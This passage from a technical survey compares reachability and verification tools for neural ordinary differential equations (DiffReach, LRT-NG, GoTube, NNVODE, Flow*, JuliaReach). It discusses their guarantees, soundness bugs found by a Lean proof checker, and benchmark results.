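Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, instead keeps the polynomials very simple so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. Each model has the form c + Az + I, where z contains the normalized variables and time. An optional term adds products of time with these variables. Storage grows with n² rather than with the number of possible polynomial terms. Since every step uses arrays of the same size, the program can also compute how the final enclosure changes with the network's weights, so training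 can penalize wide enclosures.

The tool starts each step by evaluating the previous step's Taylor model at its end time. It rewrites the resulting set in new normalized variables and updates the symbolic remainders. It then computes a polynomial by truncated Picard iteration and finds a remainder that passes the check. Finally, it combines the result with the accumulated change of variables to get a box for the whole step.

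DiffReach uses CROWN, which works backwards from the output to find linear bounds for the whole network. Propagating a linear Taylor model layer by layer would lose too much accuracy, because each layer would be relaxed without regard to the later ones. DiffReach requires CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so that they form a Taylor model whose remainder includes the gap between them. For tanh on [0.4, 0.6], for example, the gap between the two parallel lines is 0.0036.

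The paper's main text includes this gap in the remainder, but the proof in the appendix leaves it out by using the same constant in both bounds. Taken literally, the proof would imply that every network is linear. This looks like a slip in the writing, since the theorem holds once the remainder includes the gap. Shen and Chou also describe no outward rounding, so the guarantee seems to assume exact real arithmetic.

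In tests on a quadrotor's equations of motion with 128 random initial sets, DiffReach took a similar time to immrax and gave much tighter sets, while immrax returned infinite volumes in up to 95% of cases. For six quadrotors with spring-like coupling, a system with 72 state coordinates, DiffReach computed 100 steps of 0.02 in 0.20 seconds. Its position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of 100,000 sampled trajectories. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state coordinates, the computed horizontal range of the hand was 0.84, compared with 0.48 from sampling. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced the computed range to 0.74.

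Long horizons remained difficult. For one quadrotor flown by a neural controller, the median volume was 1.9 times the sampled volume at the normal horizon and 18.6 times at a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude the 42% of runs that ended with an infinite volume. With eight pieces, that share fell to 24% and the median ratio at the longest horizon fell to 6.2.

The largest systems in these tests have known equations rather than learned vector fields. Shen and Chou's neural ODE models an object that a robot pushes, and it has five state coordinates and two hidden layers of 64 units. The 72-dimensional result is therefore no evidence that the method can handle a neural ODE of that size.

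### Checking a flowpipe with a proof checker

A Taylor-model tool is a large program in which mistakes are easy to make, and a flowpipe that is slightly too small looks just like a correct one. Qian and Platzer therefore check the tool's results with a separate, much simpler program. The tool exports its polynomials, remainders and sets for every step as a certificate, and the checker repeats the Picard check and tests that each end set lies inside the next initial set. They wrote the checker in Lean 4, a proof assistant, and proved that it never accepts an invalid certificate. The guarantee still relies on Lean's compiler to compile the checker correctly.

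They extracted 17 certificates from three tools on standard polynomial systems with up to seven dimensions. The checker accepted all eight from Ariadne, including one with 134,888 steps that took about half an hour. It rejected all four from Flow* and all five from JuliaReach, a reachability toolbox written in Julia. In eight of the nine rejected certificates, the first step failed.

A rejected certificate does not prove that the enclosure is wrong, because a true enclosure can fail the Picard check. The failures did, however, lead Qian and Platzer to concrete errors on the equation dx/dt = x², whose exact solution is x(0)/(1 − x(0)t):

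- Flow* started from [7/8, 9/8] and took one step of length 1/1024. One trajectory exceeds the computed upper bound by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The tool also reported a safety condition as proved although that trajectory violates it.
- The integrator that JuliaReach uses started from x(0) = 1 and ran to time 1/8, where the exact value is 8/7. It gave no warning, but its upper bound is too low by about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is roughly 76 times the width of the whole enclosure.

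These errors are much smaller than the safety margins in most applications, but they make the enclosures unsound. Two small examples also don't show how large the error could be for another vector field, a longer horizon or different settings.

Nobody has shown that the bugs invalidate a published result on neural ODEs, and Qian and Platzer did not test any neural ODEs. The most exposed results are the tool comparisons by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, who used Flow* 2.1.0 and a version of JuliaReach from 2022 or earlier. Flow* timed out on every nonlinear model, so it produced sets only for the linear spiral, which can be checked independently with the matrix exponential. JuliaReach is the greater concern because it handled the nonlinear models and gave the smallest sets on every benchmark except the linear spiral, and an enclosure that is too small would look better in such a comparison.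 The JuliaReach sets remain unconfirmed until someone reruns those cases with a corrected version or checks their certificates.

These bugs do not affect NNVODE's own results, which use CORA's zonotopes for nonlinear ODE layers. CORA could still have errors, since the checker does not yet cover its method. Qian and Platzer also did not test DiffReach's own implementation of a Taylor-model algorithm.

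The checker accepts only polynomial fields, but this does not have to exclude tanh networks. In the example, introduce a second state v = tanh(x). Then

dx/dt = −v, dv/dt = −v + v³,

which is a polynomial system. The initial set has to contain every pair (x, tanh(x)), and the strip between the two parallel lines from the CROWN example does. For a larger network, each tanh unit adds a state coordinate, so a field with two coordinates and 100 units becomes a 102-dimensional system. This is far beyond the seven dimensions that Qian and Platzer tried, although a very small tanh network might be within reach.

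## What does a statistical reach tube guarantee?

Taylor models and zonotopes describe a whole set of states at once. Lagrangian reachability instead follows a single trajectory and bounds how far any other trajectory gets from it. The deterministic version gives a proven bound, while the statistical versions estimate the bound from sampled trajectories.

### A ball around one trajectory

Let the initial set be a ball of radius δ₀ around x₀. Write F(t, x) for the derivative of the exact flow φ_t(x) with respect to the starting point x. This matrix, the deformation gradient, describes how a tiny shift of the starting point moves the state at time t. It obeys the variational equation

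dF/dt = g′(φ_t(x)) F, F(0, x) = I,

where g′ is the Jacobian of the field and I is the identity matrix. If the norm of F(t, x) is at most Λ for every x in the ball, then

‖φ_t(x) − φ_t(x₀)‖ ≤ Λ δ₀.

Λ is called the stretching factor. For the rotating field, F is a rotation and Λ is 1, so the ball never grows, unlike the ball from Grönwall's bound.

For a nonlinear field, F depends on the starting point. LRT-NG, Gruenbacher and colleagues' deterministic tool, therefore solves the variational equation in interval arithmetic. It puts a box around the current enclosure, bounds g′ over the box, and uses that to bound F one step later. A wide box gives loose bounds on g′, which lead to a larger Λ and an even wider box, so the enclosure can blow up.

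A round ball poorly fits a set that has stretched in one direction. Under dz₁/dt = z₁ and dz₂/dt = −z₂, an initial disc of radius δ₀ becomes an ellipse with semi-axes 2.72δ₀ and 0.37δ₀ by time 1. The ellipse has the same area as the initial disc, but the smallest disc that contains it has 7.4 times that area. LRT-NG avoids this by measuring the length of a vector v as ‖Av‖, with A = A₀F⁻¹, where A₀ is the matrix for the initial ball and F is computed along the central trajectory. In the example, a ball of radius δ₀ in this metric is exactly the ellipse.

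Gruenbacher and colleagues prove that this metric minimises the ellipsoid's volume if only the central trajectory's F is considered. With interval bounds on F, the ellipsoid may extend outside the ordinary ball. Both contain the reachable set, so LRT-NG puts its next box around their intersection. It also adds the central trajectory's numerical error to the radius, and in later steps it stretches this error along with the rest of the radius.

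One test of LRT-NG used a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, with a neural ODE as the controller. The combined system has 12 coordinates. From an initial radius of 0.0001, LRT-NG reached time 1 in steps of 0.00001, while neither Flow* nor CAPD, a library for validated integration, got past time 0.135. CAPD was much faster than LRT-NG on the benchmarks it could handle.

### Sampling the surface

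Gruenbacher and colleagues proposed Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), a statistical method for the same problem. Let d(x) be the distance at time t between the trajectory from x and the trajectory from the center of the initial ball. The enclosure's radius must be at least the maximum of d over the initial ball, which lies on the ball's surface because the flow is a homeomorphism.

SLR draws random points on the surface and improves them by gradient descent on −d. It gets the gradient from F, which it computes forwards along with the trajectory, so it needs no backward pass. Let m be the largest distance found so far. The method returns the radius μm, where μ is a tolerance slightly above 1. (The pseudocode leaves out μ, but the theorem needs it.)

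Around each point x that SLR has visited, there is a cap, a patch of the surface where d cannot exceed μm. Its radius is

r = (μm − d(x))/λ,

where λ is a Lipschitz constant for d on the cap. For example, if m = 1, μ = 1.1, d(x) = 0.6 and λ = 2, then r = 0.25, and no point within 0.25 of x has a distance above 0.6 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.1. SLR gets λ from interval bounds on F. Since λ has to be valid on the whole cap and the cap's size depends on λ, it starts with a λ for the entire ball and then adjusts both. Finding a larger m widens every cap, which is the reason for the gradient descent.

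The caps do not have to cover the whole surface. If one of them contains the worst point, where d is largest, then μm is a valid radius. Suppose cap i covers a share p_i of the surface. SLR computes the probability that at least one cap contains the worst point as

1 − ∏(1 − p_i),

and keeps sampling until this reaches the required confidence, 1 − γ. If every cap covers the same share p, the number of samples needed is

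N ≥ ln γ / ln(1 − p).

For 95% confidence, caps that cover 1% of the surface require 299 samples, and caps that cover one millionth require about 3 million.

In high dimensions, even a fairly wide cap covers a minute share of the surface. With a single λ for the whole ball, m is at most λδ₀, so for μ = 1.1 the cap around the best sample has a radius of at most 0.1δ₀. The following numbers assume that every cap is this large:

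| Dimension | Share of the surface per cap | Samples for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 93 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 trillion |
| 16 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 30 quadrillion |

The required number of samples, N, grows roughly like (δ₀/r)^(n−1), where n is the dimension. Gruenbacher and colleagues state a looser asymptotic bound, with exponent 2n, and acknowledge that the running time is exponential in the dimension. Raising the confidence requires comparatively few extra samples, because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/γ. They suggest starting with a large μ, which gives wide caps, and lowering it only if the resulting ball intersects the unsafe set.

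The SLR paper contains no experiments. It says the method scales to large, real-life neural ODEs, but the sample bound gives little reason to expect that.

### What GoTube changed

In *GoTube* (2022), Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues reported that they had implemented SLR and found it too slow even for the Dubins car, a three-coordinate model of a steered vehicle. They blamed the interval bounds on λ, the gradient descent, and the computation needed to follow many trajectories. GoTube drops the gradient descent and follows large batches of samples in parallel. It also reuses samples from one time step to the next, whereas SLR starts again at each step.

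The biggest change is that GoTube estimates the Lipschitz constants statistically. At each sample x it solves the variational equation numerically and takes the norm of F, called λ_x. This is the stretching at x itself, and it may be larger nearby. To estimate how quickly it changes, GoTube computes

|λ_a − λ_b| / ‖a − b‖

for random pairs of points a and b. It repeatedly records the largest value in a group of pairs, fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and takes a high quantile, Δλ, after a correction for the limited number of maxima and for errors in the fit. The cap radius r then solves

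λ_x r + Δλ r² = μm − d(x).

With λ_x = 2, Δλ = 5 and a right-hand side of 0.1, r is 0.045. If the stretching were 2 everywhere, r would be 0.05.

GoTube does not have to bound F over a box, so the blow-up that affects LRT-NG cannot occur. The drawback is that Δλ may be too small, in which case some caps are not safe.

### What the experiments measured

Gruenbacher and colleagues compared average tube volumes on the benchmarks from the LRT-NG paper, with the same initial radii and horizons and with μ = 1.1. The last two systems in the table are cart-poles, one controlled by a liquid time-constant network (LTC) and the other by a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), both kinds of neural ODE.

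| System | Coordinates | Horizon | LRT-NG | Flow* | CAPD | GoTube, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator | 2 | 9 | 1.5e-4 | 9.8e-5 | 3.6e-4 | 8.6e-5 |
| Van der Pol | 2 | 40 | 4.2e-4 | 3.5e-4 | 1.5e-3 | 3.5e-4 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 40 | 7.9e-11 | 8.7e-10 | 1.1e-9 | 2.5e-10 |
| Dubins car | 3 | 15 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.118 | 0.026 |
| Cardiac cell | 2 | 10 | 3.7e-9 | 1.5e-8 | 4.4e-8 | 4.3e-8 |
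| Cart-pole with LTC | 12 | 0.35 | 4.5e-33 | fail | fail | 4.9e-37 |
| Cart-pole with CT-RNN | 12 | 1 | 3.9e-27 | fail | fail | 1.2e-33 |

The results are mixed on the five classical systems. On the cart-poles, GoTube's tubes have far smaller volumes than LRT-NG's, but volume exaggerates differences in high dimensions. LRT-NG's volume on the CT-RNN cart-pole is about 3 million times GoTube's, which over 12 dimensions corresponds to a tube only 3.5 times as wide. On the LTC cart-pole, it is 2.1 times as wide. A deterministic guarantee seems worth that extra width, if the tool can finish.

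GoTube's stronger result is on longer horizons. When Gruenbacher and colleagues extended both cart-pole runs to 10 seconds, every other tool's tube blew up. At 95% confidence, GoTube gave average volumes of 1.1e-19 for the CT-RNN and 8.7e-21 for the LTC. The first is the volume of a 12-dimensional ball of radius 0.026, about 260 times the initial radius. On the Dubins car, the other tubes blew up at around 20 seconds, while GoTube reached 40 seconds with 20,000 samples in an hour.

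GoTube also compared better with LRT-NG when the initial set was larger. On the robot arm with an initial radius of 0.05, GoTube's tube had an average volume of 4.1e-5 over the first 2.5 seconds, compared with 9.4e-3 for LRT-NG's. With the original radius of 0.005, LRT-NG's tube was tighter for the first 3.5 seconds, after which GoTube's was tighter.

The paper has no table of running times for the competing tools, so its claim that GoTube is faster is hard to check. Most runs had a limit of one hour. After the first time step, each step took GoTube about the same time, so its running time grew linearly with the horizon. Runs with a lower μ, used to get tighter tubes on three other CT-RNN models, took up to several hours.

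The largest of those models has 16 coordinates. Gruenbacher and colleagues call it twice as complex as anything LRT-NG can handle. That is true if only the network's own state is counted, but the cart-pole systems already have 12 coordinates in total. The smallest volume given for the 16-coordinate model is 2.1e-3 in the text and 2.1e-38 in a figure caption. These correspond to balls of radius 0.75 and 0.005, so the tube is either very loose or fairly tight. The official *GoTube* repository has scripts for reproducing the tables, but none of the tables includes this volume.

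### Does 95% mean 95%?

The probability is over the random points the algorithm draws. A confidence of 95% should mean that, over many runs with new samples, at least 95% of the resulting balls would contain the entire reachable set. It does not mean that 95% of trajectories stay inside a given ball.

The published GoTube theorem defines the maximum over a set of m points in the initial ball, not over the whole ball. This makes it weaker than the surrounding text, which describes a tube that encloses all executions, as a safety proof requires.

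There also seems to be a gap in how SLR combines the caps. The product 1 − ∏(1 − p_i) would be right if a cap's size did not depend on where its sample landed. But caps are large where d(x) is small, and the worst point lies where d is large, so the caps near it are small. The product may therefore overstate the chance that the large caps contain the worst point. GoTube also computes its confidence from the individual cap radii, apparently with the same product.

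A linear example with 12 coordinates shows how much this can matter. Let dz₁/dt = 0, let every other coordinate obey dz_i/dt = −10z_i, and start from a ball of radius 1 around the origin. By time 1 the other coordinates are almost zero, so d(x) is nearly |x₁| and its maximum is 1. F is constant with norm 1, so the Lipschitz constants have no error.

With μ = 1.1, GoTube's radius is large enough only if some sample has |x₁| of at least 0.909. About one random surface point in 60,000 does, so 95% confidence takes about 180,000 samples. But the product reaches 95% after about 1,000 samples, because most samples have a small |x₁| and therefore a very wide cap, even though none of those caps contains the worst point. The actual probability that the radius is large enough is about 2% after 1,000 samples and 28% after 20,000.

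After 1,000 samples, the best |x₁| is typically about 0.81, so the resulting ball has a radius of about 0.9 instead of 1. Only about 3 in 100,000 surface points start trajectories that end outside it. This would be good enough for many purposes, but it is not a 95% guarantee that the ball contains every trajectory. SLR would do better in this example because gradient descent leads from almost any starting point to the maximum.

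The convergence proofs avoid the problem by replacing every cap radius with a common lower bound. A stopping rule could do the same, but it would then need sample sizes like those in the earlier table, which are infeasible for 12 or 16 coordinates.

### Rare regions and the Lipschitz estimate

GoTube's Δλ comes from the differences between sampled points. If a small part of the surface stretches much more than the rest, the samples may miss it. For example, 20,000 random samples have a 98% chance of missing a region that covers one millionth of the surface. The fitted distribution can extrapolate beyond the largest observed value only if the unseen values follow the same pattern as the observed ones.

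The statistical correction does not remove this assumption, because it bounds only how often a random pair of points has a quotient larger than Δλ. A safe cap requires the bound to hold at every point in the cap. Violations are less likely when the vector field is smooth and the horizon is short, and more likely when the horizon is long and trajectories diverge strongly, which is where GoTube has the biggest advantage over other tools.

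SLR's interval bound on λ avoids this weakness because it covers every point in the cap. A possible compromise is to bound λ deterministically where that is computationally feasible and sample only for the maximum, but the number of samples would still grow exponentially with the dimension.

### From one ball to a whole tube

Each ball's confidence of 1 − γ applies to one time step. If each of k balls fails with probability at most γ, the union bound guarantees only that all of them hold with probability at least 1 − kγ, which is zero for γ = 0.05 and k = 20. The SLR paper says that the whole tube also has confidence 1 − γ because it is a series of such balls, but this does not follow.

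The true probability may be much higher. GoTube uses the same samples at every step, so its failures probably tend to occur together, but nobody has proved a better bound for it. The simple remedy is to divide γ by k. For 95% confidence over 100 steps, each step needs γ = 0.0005, which takes only about 2.5 times as many samples as γ = 0.05 if the caps stay the same size.

The guarantees of SLR and GoTube cover only the discrete time steps, not the times between them, so their tubes are not flowpipes. If the speed is at most v throughout a step of length h, increasing the radius of the ball at the start of the step by vh makes the ball cover the whole step. The guess-and-check procedure of a validated integrator can prove that v bounds the speed.

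Unlike LRT-NG, neither method adds a term to the radius for the solver's error. The extra 10% from μ = 1.1 does not cover this error, because the caps already use that margin.

If a model always uses the same fixed-step solver, the solver map may be the right object to verify anyway. When a Runge-Kutta method solves the original and variational equations together with the same steps, the computed F is exactly the derivative of the solver map, apart from rounding. The cap argument then applies to the solver's output. The steps must be small enough to keep the solver map one-to-one, or the worst point may not be on the surface. An adaptive solver can make the map discontinuous, in which case no Lipschitz constant exists.

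### Random trajectories instead of the worst one

A weaker guarantee is much easier to get. Suppose the starting points in use are drawn at random from the same distribution as the samples. If N sampled trajectories have a maximum distance of m, the next random trajectory exceeds m with a probability of at most 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 trajectories is equally likely to be the farthest. So 19 samples are enough for the next trajectory to stay within m with a probability of at least 95%, and 19,000 samples are enough for all of the next 1,000 trajectories to do so with the same probability.

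These numbers do not depend on the dimension, and the argument uses no Lipschitz constants. If the m points in GoTube's theorem are meant to be random, this ranking argument gives the same kind of guarantee much more simply. Conformal prediction, a general method for attaching error bounds to predictions, uses the same argument.

The 299 samples from the cap calculation also let us say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of starting points lead to a distance above m. In the 12-coordinate example, this statement is true and useful as a description of typical behaviour.

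Neither statement covers a starting point that someone has deliberately chosen. An adversarial attack on a classifier searches for the rare inputs that random sampling misses, so local robustness requires a worst-case bound. A bound on random trajectories may be enough for a vehicle whose starting position varies with sensor noise, if the noise in operation follows the distribution used for sampling.

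*TubeDAgger* (2025) applies statistical reach tubes to imitation learning, in which a new controller learns from an expert. It uses the tubes to decide when the expert should take over during training, where an occasional miss matters less.

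## Which tools handle neural ODEs, and how do they compare?

Any tool that encloses solutions of nonlinear differential equations can in principle accept a neural ODE, but the network makes the equations long, and most models also have ordinary layers before or after the ODE. Of the 15 verification tools that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues listed in 2022, only GoTube and their own NNVODE accepted a purely continuous neural ODE without changes. CORA, Flow* and JuliaReach needed small adaptations, another five might have worked with similar effort, and the other five could verify only ordinary networks. Of the 15, only NNVODE handled models that mix ODE layers with ordinary ones.

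### How NNVODE works

NNVODE extends NNV and has a separate method for each of three kinds of layer.

For ordinary layers it uses star sets. A star set contains every point c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m whose coefficients satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case where the only inequalities are −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The extra inequalities help with ReLU. If a unit's input x lies in [−1, 1], the star gets a new coefficient for the output y, with

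y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

These inequalities describe a triangle with half the area of the narrowest parallel band around ReLU. NNVODE also has an exact option for ReLU, which splits the star at x = 0 and follows both pieces. This can double the number of stars at every unit whose input could be positive or negative. NNVODE supports only the approximate method for tanh and sigmoid. For convolutional and pooling layers, it uses a version of the star set designed for images.

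For a linear ODE layer, NNVODE applies the matrix exponential to the star's centre and vectors and leaves its inequalities unchanged. This gives the exact set, apart from numerical error. The field can have several linear layers in a row, because their matrices multiply into one. NNVODE takes this method from Bak and Duggirala, who call it simulation-equivalent reachability. It covers the time steps of a simulation but not the times between them.

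CORA handles nonlinear ODE layers, enclosing their reachable sets with zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes. The user can fix the step size and other settings or let CORA adapt them.

Between some of these layers, the tool has to convert the set from one representation to another. Converting a zonotope to a star loses nothing, since every zonotope is already a star. To convert a star to a zonotope, the tool has to drop some inequalities. In the ReLU example, keeping only the ranges of x and y would turn the triangle into a box with four times the area. Even the parallel band, which is a zonotope, has twice the triangle's area. A model that alternates ReLU layers with nonlinear ODE layers loses precision this way each time a set enters an ODE layer. Linear ODE layers avoid this loss because they accept stars directly.

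### What it could verify

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran all their experiments on a desktop computer and allowed two hours to compute each reachable set. They first compared CORA's four methods on models of a damped oscillator, with up to two added dimensions. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Added dimensions | Zonotope, fixed | Zonotope, adaptive | Polynomial zonotope, fixed | Polynomial zonotope, adaptive |
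|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0 | 574.5 | 201.7 | 654.0 |
| 1 | 146.4 | 4,205.0 | 1,573.9 | 3,440.9 |
| 2 | 441.0 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Each added dimension made the fastest method take three or four times as long. The adaptive methods save the user from choosing settings, but the adaptive zonotopes took 17 to 29 times as long as the fixed ones and produced almost the same final set.

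It is unclear how hard this test was, because the main text treats the oscillator's ODE layer as nonlinear but the appendix describes it as three linear layers. If the appendix is right, there is no linearization error, which would explain why the four final sets hardly differ. NNVODE's exact method would then have been the obvious choice, and a tanh field of the same size could take longer than the times reported here.

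The next test used six randomly generated models, from XS to XXL. Each had two nonlinear ODE layers, with ordinary tanh layers before, between and after them. The number of state coordinates in each ODE layer rose from two to five across the models. Times are in seconds.

| Initial uncertainty | XS | S | M | L | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57.0 | 16.2 | 59.3 | 61.8 | 168.3 | 223.9 |
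| 0.02 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 42.2 | 41.0 | 262.4 | 115.4 |
| 0.04 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 37.6 | 72.9 | 1,226.3 | 243.6 |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues conclude that the number of ODE states affects the time most and that extra inputs and outputs matter little. The overall trend fits, but one random network per size is thin evidence. XL and XXL both have five states per ODE layer, yet XL took five times as long on the largest initial set. The particular weights seem to matter at least as much as the size. (The 57 seconds for XS came from the first run, so it may include a one-off start-up cost.)

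NNVODE handled far larger ODE layers in classifiers for MNIST's handwritten digits. Each of the six models had one linear ODE layer. Three had only fully connected layers elsewhere, and three had convolutional layers. For each kind of perturbation, the tool tried to prove that the label stayed the same for 50 random images. The table shows the largest perturbations, which changed either every pixel by up to 2 or 80 pixels by up to 25.5, on a scale from 0 to 255.

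| Model | ODE states | Test accuracy | Proved, all pixels | Seconds per image | Proved, 80 pixels | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 10 | 97.0% | 98% | 0.12 | 98% | 0.03 |
| Fully connected, medium | 16 | 97.7% | 98% | 0.21 | 98% | 0.04 |
| Fully connected, large | 16 | 97.6% | 96% | 0.50 | 96% | 0.07 |
| Convolutional, small | 676 | 97.1% | 86% | 17.6 | 78% | 4.5 |
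| Convolutional, medium | 1,690 | 98.1% | 100% | 294 | 100% | 182 |
| Convolutional, large | 2,704 | 96.0% | 100% | 1,736 | 100% | 779 |

The interval method of Sayed and colleagues verified no images on ODE layers with 676 and 1,690 states when every pixel was uncertain, so the exact linear step makes a real difference. The perturbations are small, though, since a change of 2 is less than 1% of the pixel range.

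The state counts also make the ODE layers look harder than they are. In each convolutional model, the field first maps the state to 10 units and then back to full size. Its matrix is therefore a product A = W₂W₁, where W₁ has only 10 rows, and the exponential series becomes

e^(AT) = I + W₂ M W₁

for some 10-by-10 matrix M. Apart from a constant shift, the flow can change a state only within a 10-dimensional subspace, even if the state has 2,704 coordinates. These results say nothing about how NNVODE would cope with a nonlinear ODE layer of that size.

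### Four tools on the same models

For the comparison with Flow*, GoTube and JuliaReach, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used purely continuous models, because the other tools could not process mixed ones. The models were a two-dimensional spiral in a linear and a tanh version, the five-dimensional fixed-point attractor, and a cart-pole with a neural controller. The table gives running times in seconds. (They also ran both spirals with an uncertainty of 0.05, with similar results.)

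| Model | Horizon | Initial uncertainty | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 | 0.01 | 4.0 | no result | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Linear spiral | 10 | 0.1 | 3.7 | no result | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 | 0.01 | timeout | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 | 0.1 | timeout | 106.5 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
| Attractor | 0.5 | 0.01 | timeout | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
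| Attractor | 2.5 | 0.01 | timeout | 42.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Attractor | 10 | 0.01 | timeout | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cart-pole | 0.1 | 0.0001 | timeout | 183.0 | 3.2 | 67.9 |
| Cart-pole | 1 | 0.0001 | timeout | 1,590.9 | 13.8 | 404.3 |
| Cart-pole | 2 | 0.0001 | timeout | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

In the paper's results, JuliaReach was fastest in six of the 12 runs, and NNVODE and Flow* in three each, which contradicts the paper's claim that JuliaReach is the fastest tool "across the board". JuliaReach has a clear advantage only on the cart-pole, where it was 24 times as fast as NNVODE and 86 times as fast as GoTube with a horizon of 2 seconds. On the attractor with the longest horizon, NNVODE was almost four times as fast as JuliaReach.

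The paper compares the sizes of the sets only in plots. JuliaReach produced the smallest sets on every nonlinear model, but this result is provisional because of the integrator error that Qian and Platzer found. GoTube produced the largest sets in most cases, and the gap widened as the models became more complex.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they are not experts in every tool. They tried three to five combinations of settings for each and kept the best result. This matters most for Flow*, whose timeouts may be due more to the chosen polynomial degree than to the program. Flow* and JuliaReach both use Taylor models on these problems, but with very different polynomials. The JuliaReach runs used degree 5 in time and degree 1 in the initial state, which gives 78 coefficients per coordinate for the 12-coordinate cart-pole. The Flow* runs on the cart-pole used total degrees of 30, 20 and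 8. A polynomial of degree 8 in 12 coordinates and time can have 203,490 terms, and one of degree 30 can have about 37 billion.

This explanation works less well for the nonlinear spiral, where even degree 20 allows only 1,771 terms. But Flow* had to take 5,000 steps of 0.002 there, so it had less than 1.5 seconds for each.

Two tools can compute very different sets even when they use the same algorithm. In tests by Sayed and colleagues, NNV 2.0 enclosed the attractor in a set about eight times as large as CORA's in one pair of coordinates. If NNV 2.0 still passed nonlinear ODE layers to CORA, as NNVODE did, the difference must come from the settings or from how NNV handles the sets before and after CORA's computation.

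### Why GoTube's own tests rank it first

Gruenbacher and colleagues present GoTube as the best tool for long horizons and large models, but in the comparison above it is the slowest tool to finish on every nonlinear model. Both results can be right because the two sets of measurements hardly overlap.

The GoTube paper does not test JuliaReach or CORA. Flow* is the only one of GoTube's competitors that appears in both comparisons, and it fails on the cart-pole in both.

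GoTube's main success was the 10-second cart-pole run. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues stopped at 2 seconds, so neither paper shows whether JuliaReach or NNVODE could have reached 10. Gruenbacher and colleagues concede that GoTube may not give smaller volumes on small tasks and short horizons unless the tolerance μ is very close to 1. The NNVODE comparison consists mostly of such tasks and used μ = 1.5 instead of the 1.1 in GoTube's main tests. For the same sampled maximum, the larger μ makes the ball 1.36 times as wide and, in 12 dimensions, gives it about 41 times the volume.

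GoTube's running times depend on the hardware and the number of balls. GoTube ran on a GPU in its own tests, while the NNVODE paper lists only a CPU. In the NNVODE tests, extending the cart-pole run from one to two seconds of simulated time took GoTube another 1,475 seconds. At that rate, a 10-second run would take about four hours, but Gruenbacher and colleagues completed one within their one-hour limit. The NNVODE comparison also used a new ball every 0.01 time units. GoTube does not build each ball from the previous one, so it could use fewer without weakening the guarantee for those that remain. Flowpipe tools have less freedom to use fewer steps, because longer steps usually increase their error bounds.

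GoTube may not have started from the same initial set as the other tools. LRT-NG's cart-pole test, which the GoTube paper reuses, has a radius of 0.0001, and the NNVODE paper gives 0.0001 as the initial uncertainty. But GoTube starts from a ball, whereas an uncertainty in each coordinate describes a box. In 12 dimensions, a box with half-width 0.0001 has about 3,000 times the volume of a ball with that radius, and its corners are 3.5 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. GoTube had an easier problem than the other tools if it started from a ball of radius 0.0001, and a harder one if it started from a ball large enough to contain the box.

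The papers also measure the size of reachable sets differently. Gruenbacher and colleagues average the volume over the whole tube, while the NNVODE plots show only two coordinates at a time. Volume includes every coordinate but exaggerates differences in width, and a ball looks very loose in a plot of two coordinates that have barely stretched. *Verse* (2026) compares its tool with CORA and JuliaReach on six standard problems, none of them a neural ODE. Because the three tools store sets in different shapes, it puts a box around each set and compares the boxes' diagonals. The diagonal is a better measure because it depends on every coordinate but, being a length, doesn't exaggerate differences in width as volume does.

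Even with equal settings, some tools would give deterministic guarantees and others statistical ones. It makes sense to try a flowpipe tool first, then GoTube if the flowpipe grows too wide to be useful and a statistical guarantee is enough. NNVODE is the only tool in this comparison that handles models with both ordinary and ODE layers.

### Later releases and the missing benchmark

NNVODE's methods became part of NNV, and later releases kept them. NNV's tool descriptions in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* all list neural ODEs. The new features in the latest version, NNV3, are for other problems, such as graph networks, video and perturbed weights. The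 same group entered a Python successor, n2v, in the 2026 competition. Its description mentions star sets, zonotopes and boxes but not neural ODEs, so users who need ODE layers may have to stay with the MATLAB version.

NNV placed fifth in the 2026 competition, CORA sixth and n2v eighth, but these rankings are little evidence of how well the tools handle neural ODEs. Judging by their names, none of the competition's 30 benchmarks is a neural ODE. The closest is LSNC-ReLU, in which a small ReLU network approximates the dynamics of a two-dimensional quadrotor, but the task is to check a stability condition rather than compute where trajectories go.

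The competition's format makes neural ODEs awkward to include. Models must be in ONNX, a file format for networks that has no standard operation for solving a differential equation. The organisers also check each counterexample by running the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. This check would work for a neural ODE with a fixed-step solver, which can be unrolled into an ordinary network. For the exact flow, the organisers would need a validated integrator to confirm that a trajectory violates the property.

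ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, is closer in subject. Reports on its category for neural control systems have appeared since 2019. In that category's problems, a network usually controls a machine whose equations are known, so the vector field is not a learned network. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had to replace the car's equations with learned ones to turn the category's cruise-control problem into a test for neural ODEs.

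Some tools for neural control systems could still be useful here. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define such a system by the update

x_new = x + (F(x) + B u(x) + ε) δ,

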